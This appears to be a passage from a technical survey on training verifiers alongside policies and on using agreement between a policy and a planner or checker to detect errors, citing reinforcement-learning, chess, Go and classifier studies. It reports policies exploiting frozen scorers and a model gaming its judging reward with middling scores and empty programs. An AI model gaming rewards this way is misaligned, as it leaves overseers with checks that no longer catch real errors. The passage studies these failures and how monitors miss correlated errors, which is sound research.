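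Hong and colleagues prevented this by updating the scorer at every step. A rule-based program picked one of the policy's answers that matched the known result. A language model rewrote that answer so that it ended in a wrong result, and the scorer learned to rate the original above the rewrite. In a test, the program accepted only 345 of 549 right answers, often missing the others because of their format, but only 15 of the 360 answers it accepted were wrong. It could therefore supply reliable examples of right answers, although it would reject many right answers if used as the scorer by itself.

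With the updated scorer, the Llama model reached 42.7%. Using the program's verdicts directly as the reward gave 42.2%, so nearly all of the improvement was available without a trained scorer. The updates hardly changed the scorer's accuracy on a standard test (89.4% before the policy's training and about 89.7% during it), so the test did not detect the weakness that the policy exploited.

Freezing the verifier removed most of its benefit in Pan and colleagues' experiments. Averaged over four benchmarks, the model's first answers were right 36.9% of the time when the verifier kept learning, 33.4% when it was frozen, and 33.1% with majority labels alone.

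Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found a larger difference on one benchmark. They also trained a single model in both roles without outside labels, but the verifier's use depended on how many answers agreed. If at least 60% agreed, the majority answer became a training example for the verifier. If fewer than 40% agreed, the verifier checked the five most common answers, and an answer had to pass more than half of its checks to become the training label. On AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, freezing the verifier reduced accuracy from 18.2% to 9.8%. The frozen verifier's error rate rose above 35% as the policy changed.

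However, the verifier alone does not account for most of this method's overall gain. The training also rewarded correct answers of unusual length, to keep the solutions varied. Without that reward, adding the verifier raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 35.8% to 37.0%, and slightly lowered accuracy on two of them. With both, average accuracy reached 42.3%.

### Scorers that learn from the policy's own errors

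Updating a scorer on the policy's answers can make it better at its job but worse on general tests. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) first trained a scorer for image descriptions to prefer a caption from the web over a copy with errors added, such as a fence of the wrong colour. They then retrained it on pairs of right and wrong answers from the policy, labelled by automatic checks.

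When the retrained scorer chose among 16 captions, its choice mentioned objects absent from the image 5.1 percentage points less often than the policy's default caption did. Earlier scorers trained on altered captions had brought no such improvement. But on a standard benchmark, which contains errors made by other models rather than by this policy, the retrained scorer's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for two of the earlier scorers.

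The same automatic check labelled the training captions and measured the improvement, so the result applies only to missing objects, not to accuracy in general. The researchers retrained the scorer only once and did not update the policy alongside it. They found a similar pattern for generated images, where a retrained scorer raised the share that passed an automatic check by 5.4 points over random selection.

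In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and score them in pairs, updating both roles together. Real test cases determined which programs were correct. Compared with training on writing alone, this raised the accuracy of the model's first attempts by 2.9, 2.7 and 8.7 percentage points on three programming benchmarks, with the same number of training samples per problem. Judging programs written during training also worked better than judging programs collected beforehand.

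Learning to judge answers can improve the policy as well as the check. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model only to judge its own answers, with labels from a rule-based checker. This training also improved the answers the model wrote.

### Where the labels come from

In most of these results, joint training helps when correct labels come from outside the policy and scorer, and entrenches errors when the two produce the labels themselves. *Cooper* used known answers as the outside labels and *V1* used test cases, while AlphaZero's training loop gets them from finished games. In the *Soft-SVeRL* run that collapsed, the model's own verdicts were the only reward.

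The two methods that combine majority votes with a verifier are exceptions, since they improved without outside labels. A majority vote contains information that a single verdict lacks. If a model's mistakes are scattered and the right answer is its most common one, the vote selects that answer, and the verifier can learn from the difference between common and rare answers. The vote does not help when the most common answer is wrong and the verifier also accepts it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the verifier still accepted about half of the wrong majority labels, so training continued to reward those errors.

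Average accuracy can hide this damage. In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, training a Qwen model on majority labels alone raised its average accuracy on six benchmarks from 31.3% to 32.7%. But the chance that at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 63.3% to 51.3%, so best-of-N would more often have no right answer to select. With the verifier and the reward for varied lengths, that chance rose to 70.0%, almost the same as the 70.2% from training on true labels. True labels still gave higher average accuracy (45.6% versus 42.5%), but after a further training stage without the length reward, the label-free method was ahead on the three benchmarks reported.

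Outside labels are not always enough either. Singh and colleagues had to block two shortcuts even though the test cases labelled every program correctly. In one, the model gave every program a middling score, which kept it from being badly wrong, so they rewarded only scores within 0.2 of the truth on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other, the model could earn a reward by writing empty programs and correctly judging them wrong, which gave it an incentive to write programs that were easy to judge. They removed that incentive by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

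## What agreement between policy and planner tells an observer

In most positions nobody knows the right move, so an observer cannot count errors. The observer can still compare the policy's top-ranked move with the move the planner plays, and treat a difference as a sign of a possible error. How strongly agreement suggests that the move is right depends on how often the planner repeats the policy's mistakes.

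### Four cases

| | Planner right | Planner wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | No alarm, unless they choose different moves that are equally good | Alarm: the search has spoiled a right choice |
| Policy wrong | Alarm: the search has corrected a mistake | No alarm if they choose the same wrong move |

If the policy and the planner are both wrong but choose different moves, their disagreement still signals an error. Disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate further, not to play the planner's move.

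False alarms almost never occurred on Leela's mate puzzles, which have one clearly winning move, but ordinary positions often have several good moves. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) compared KataGo's policy with its search in four complete games. The two chose the same move on 53% to 64% of turns, depending on the game and the network, so an alarm based on disagreement would have flagged more than a third of turns. Two searches with the same network can also disagree. In Braun's chess program, a search of 600 visits chose the same move as one of 10,000 visits in only 72.4% of positions.

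An observer could ignore differences between moves that the search rates almost equally. This would remove many false alarms but also some real ones, because KataGo gave winning and losing moves similar values in the Go endgames.

### What silence is worth

Let e be the policy's error rate and f the share of its right choices that set off the alarm. Let m be the miss rate, which for this alarm counts only errors where the planner chooses the same wrong move. When the two agree, the chance that their move is wrong is

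e × m / (e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f)).

Suppose the policy chooses wrongly in 1% of positions and the planner wrongly flags 5% of the policy's right choices. In 10,000 positions, the policy makes 9,900 right choices and 100 wrong ones, and the planner accepts 9,405 of the right ones. It also accepts one wrong choice if it misses 1% of the policy's errors, or 60 if it misses 60%.

| Miss rate | Chance of error when they agree | Chance of error when they disagree |
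|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 15% |
| 60% | 0.6% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 1% | 1% |

If the planner misses 1% of the policy's errors, agreement between the two makes an error about 94 times less likely. If it misses 60%, agreement cuts the risk by less than half. At 95%, wrong choices pass as often as right ones, so disagreement gives an observer no information about whether a choice is wrong.

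The false alarm rate hardly affects how reliable agreement is. If it rose from 5% to 40% and the miss rate stayed at 1%, the chance that the policy is wrong when the planner agrees with it would rise only from 0.011% to 0.017%. But the chance that an alarm reflects a real policy error would fall from 17% to 2.4%, and people might stop investigating alarms.

McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Disagreement*, measured such an alarm outside games. Two classifiers rated the severity of 82,332 records of network traffic, some of them attacks. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and the other copied the ratings of the most similar past cases. The forest was wrong on 19.3% of the records and the other classifier on 19.7%. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.5 times the 3.8% expected if their errors were independent.

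The forest and the other method gave the same wrong rating on 9,722 records, so checking for disagreement would miss about 61% of the forest's errors. They agreed on roughly 71,000 records, and agreement lowered the chance that the forest was wrong only from 19.3% to 13.7%. The two methods work very differently, but they used the same features and training data.

### The miss rate on the positions that matter

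A planner's miss rate varies with the positions it faces. With 1,600 simulations, Leela's search missed at most 0.2% of the policy's errors in the pawn endgame, while KataGo's search may have missed around 63% on the hardest Go endgame problems. Against opponents who build rings, KataGo lost nearly every game, even with thousands of simulations per move.

Suppose a planner will face 100,000 positions. In 99,900 ordinary ones, the rates are those in the first row of the table. In the other 100, which contain rings, the policy is always wrong and the planner repeats 96 of its mistakes. A test on ordinary positions would put the chance of error after agreement at 0.01%. Across all the positions, the chance is 0.11%, ten times as high. Whenever the two agree in a ring position, the move is wrong.

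An observer should therefore measure the miss rate separately for each kind of position where an error would be serious, which requires knowing what kinds exist. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* describes a way to look for unfamiliar ones. The researchers had AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move its search gave the lowest probability. They found 10,241 endgame positions that the value output badly misjudged in 4×4 tic-tac-toe and 52,768 in Connect Four. The method finds weaknesses but does not show how often they would matter in normal use.

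### Why a falling alarm rate is ambiguous

If the policy and the search disagree less often as training continues, the policy may have become more accurate. It may also have learned the search's mistakes, because programs such as Leela and KataGo train the policy to imitate the search.

Take 1,000 positions in which the policy is wrong 100 times and the planner 50 times. In 40 of these, the planner repeats the policy's wrong move, and in the other 10 it replaces a right move with a wrong one. Training then makes the policy copy this planner exactly:

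| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Policy errors | 100 | 50 |
| Alarms | 70 | 0 |
| Positions where they agree | 930 | 1,000 |
| Chance of error when they agree | 4.3% | 5% |

The policy's error rate has halved, but the policy now makes ten mistakes that it did not make before. The policy and the planner now always agree, so an observer learns nothing from their agreement. In practice the search also changes, since it uses the new policy as its prior.

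The results of finished games can correct the search from outside, but they provide less information than the search does, since each game supplies a policy target for every move and only one independent result. This can slow the training of the value output, and Trudeau and Bowling (2023) note in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that search improves the policy only while the value estimates are accurate enough. The policy may therefore learn to match the search before game results correct the search's errors.

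In Kong and colleagues' Connect Four experiments, the policy loss, which falls as the policy comes to match the search, dropped quickly early in training. The finished program still matched the exact solver on only 78.5% of moves.

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen propose the gap between policy and search as a measure of a network's strength, since stronger KataGo networks tended to agree more with their own searches. In a 2019 professional game, agreement rose from 53% for the weakest of four networks to 61% for the strongest. But the networks' relative strength was already known from games they had played, and the gap alone could not have shown that the stronger ones were right more often. They also suggest that a strong network might improve by learning from its own searches without new games. This would shrink the gap even where the search was wrong, and there would be no game results to reveal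 the mistake.

Braun's experiments show that closer agreement with a deeper search does not always help training either. He trained a controller to divide a limited search budget so that the results came closer to those of a much deeper search. The results did come closer, but networks trained on them were about 60 to 100 Elo points weaker than networks trained with ordinary searches. Some positions received so little search that the result stayed close to the policy's own probabilities. Braun suggests that a network can learn little from such targets even when they agree with a deep search.

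McDonnell and colleagues found that a better classifier can also make disagreement a weaker warning of errors. A larger random forest was right slightly more often, but disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8% of records, and the share of the system's errors that occurred during agreement rose from 55.5% to 57.2%. The changes are small, and the researchers also changed the number of input features.

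### What an observer can monitor

The chosen move is the simplest signal, but it ignores everything that happens before another move takes the lead. The distance between the prior P and the search's visit shares π can reveal a change earlier. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ π(a) log(π(a) / P(a)).

In the earlier example, where the policy gave the better of two moves a prior of only 0.01, the distance is 0.40 after eight simulations, 2.7 after 100 and 3.8 after 800. After eight simulations the planner still plays the policy's move, so comparing the moves shows no disagreement, but the visit shares have already moved away from the prior.

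KataGo uses the difference between the policy and the search result, called policy surprise, to decide which positions to train on more often. Braun's program draws 70% of its training positions this way and the rest at random, because a large surprise can also come from search noise or outdated targets.

Observers should compare the distance between the prior and the visit shares only across searches of similar length. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* proved that the selection rule keeps the visit shares close to the prior when the search is short. Moves that the search never visits add nothing to the distance, so the distance cannot reveal a winning move that the search skipped.

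The third signal is the change in the estimated value as the search proceeds. It can reveal a misjudged position even if the chosen move stays the same. Braun's program uses this signal to start new training games more often from positions where the search substantially corrected the network's value.

A search's value estimate can be stable and still wrong. In a Go endgame with only one winning move, Haque and colleagues found that KataGo's search switched among three losing moves as it grew to 200,000 nodes, while its estimate of the winning chance stayed between about 30% and 34%, when the correct figure was 100%. An observer would have seen the move change but would not have noticed that the estimate was wrong.

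| Signal | What it can reveal | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen move | Corrected mistakes and spoiled choices | Equally good moves cause false alarms |
| Distance between prior and visits | A better move that is gaining visits | Depends on the length of the search |
| Change in value | A misjudged position, even if the move stays the same | The search may stop before the value changes |

The limit on the value signal can apply in normal play. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela stops searching once no other move can overtake the most visited one, so an observer may never see a correction that a longer search would have made. None of the three signals detects an error that the network repeats throughout the tree. In the ring positions, KataGo's confidence stayed high until shortly before it lost its stones.

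All three signals also depend on the program running the network correctly. Braun found that the software that optimized his network for speed sometimes changed the network's predictions while reporting success. On 516 positions, the distance between the original and altered policies was about 1.05, compared with 0.0012 after the repair. Comparing the altered policy with a search that used the same faulty software would not have identified the cause. Braun now compares each optimized network directly with the original.

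### Ways to estimate independence

Endgame tables and exact solvers give the correct answers for some positions, so an observer can count shared errors directly, but finding enough policy errors is difficult. If the planner catches all n policy errors in a sample, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 policy errors, or 30,000 positions if the policy errs in 1% of them. The result applies only to similar positions, and solvers cannot handle most openings and middle games.

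A tester can plant an error by lowering the prior of a move known to be right, then check whether the search still finds the move. With the settings used earlier, a search first tries a move with a prior of 0.01 after about 180 simulations, so a search of 800 simulations will often correct this error. But the test changes only the policy output, whereas a natural error may affect the value output too. To imitate a natural error, the tester would also have to know how much to change the values, which is what the test was supposed to find out. Adding another model's wrong answers to a best-of-N batch has a similar weakness, since the reward model may detect those more easily than the policy's own errors.

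A second planner with a separately trained network can still have the same blind spots as the first, as the ring attacks showed, so agreement between the two leaves the same uncertainty as before. McDonnell and colleagues replaced one of their classifiers with a different type, a support vector machine. On the network data, disagreement rose from 13.8% to 23.1%, and the system underestimated the severity of fewer cases. On hospital records, the same change reduced disagreement from 45.0% to 21.4%, and dangerous underestimates rose by 3.1 percentage points. A checker that uses a different method can therefore be less independent than the one it replaces.

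Language models make more similar errors as they become more capable. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. They also suggest that using a different architecture may not be enough to prevent it.

Replacing the planner's priors or evaluations one at a time can help locate an error, but neither test is conclusive. A search with equal priors may choose a different move only because it is too shallow. A new evaluator shows which choice was right only if it is exact or clearly more accurate than the old one, and it may share the old one's errors.

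### Consistency tests

Some mistakes are detectable without knowing the right answer, because two evaluations contradict each other. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela on four rules:

- When a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either, if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
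- Exchanging the two sides' positions should give an equivalent evaluation.
- Playing the engine's recommended move should leave the evaluation nearly unchanged.

The tests used 200,000 generated positions for the second rule and 400,000 positions from master games for each of the others. With 400 search nodes, evaluations that should have matched differed by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 0.6% of the rotation and reflection tests. The rate was 0.2% for recommended moves, 0.05% for forced moves and 0.01% for exchanged sides. In one master game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could force mate.

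For recommended moves, Fluri and colleagues also varied the length of the search:

| Search nodes | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 53.9% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| 400 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 3,200 | 6.5% | 0.03% | below 0.01% |

Search removed most of the large contradictions. Of the positions where the network alone was off by more than 0.5, at most about 1% can still have been off by that much after a 400-node search. Increasing the budget from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold.

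Random testing also underestimates how many severe failures exist. When Fluri and colleagues rotated or reflected random positions, the evaluation at 1,600 nodes changed by more than 0.5 for 0.05% of them. When a program repeatedly modified positions to increase this difference, the share was 0.2% to 0.5%.

If a network's evaluations of two positions contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction doesn't prove which one, and it may not affect the best move. Passing a consistency test proves less, since the network can make the same mistake on both positions. In Go, swapping the single stone that closes a ring works as a consistency test, and it exposed the transformer's error at once. But researchers chose that stone because they already knew about the ring weakness.

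Results also depend on how deep the search goes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier studies of Stockfish. Méndez and colleagues searched ten half-moves deep and found contradictions for every rule they tested. Martin and colleagues found far fewer when they searched deeper and used positions from real games.

Hu and colleagues tested six language models from 2025 as chess evaluators. They rotated positions without pawns by 180 degrees, and each model's evaluations of the original and rotated positions were within three pawns of each other in at most 10.6% of pairs. On four other tests, GPT-5.1 was the most consistent, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's evaluations were the most accurate.

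Improving one kind of consistency may not improve others. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each forecasting question together with its opposite. Large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of pairs, but contradictions between its answers to different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Statistical methods can sometimes estimate accuracy from how often several systems agree. For questions with two possible answers, a result in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) implies that

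policy accuracy = agreement rate + checker's error rate − 2 × P(both wrong).

Suppose the policy and planner agree 95% of the time and the planner is wrong 5% of the time. The policy is always right if the two are never wrong together, but it is right only 90% of the time if it makes the same mistake whenever the planner is wrong. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, so an observer needs other evidence of how often they share errors.

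*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as a rule that two categories cannot both apply to the same item. A violation proves that at least one classifier is wrong. On four real datasets, the method's estimates came within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. It still assumes that classifiers are more likely to be right when they agree.

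Adding systems can expose some dependence between their errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) uses four classifiers and estimates their accuracy from each group of three, assuming their errors are independent. In its experiments, the estimates from different groups matched when the errors were weakly correlated and conflicted when they were strongly correlated. However, Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Chen (2026) that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a group are wrong at once.

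Four classifiers with the same blind spot can also give matching estimates of their error rates. Suppose all four are wrong together on 10% of questions, and each is wrong independently on 5% of the rest. Each one's true error rate is 14.5%. Because the four behave alike, estimating the error rate from agreement rates, on the assumption that errors are independent, gives about 4.5% for every group of three.
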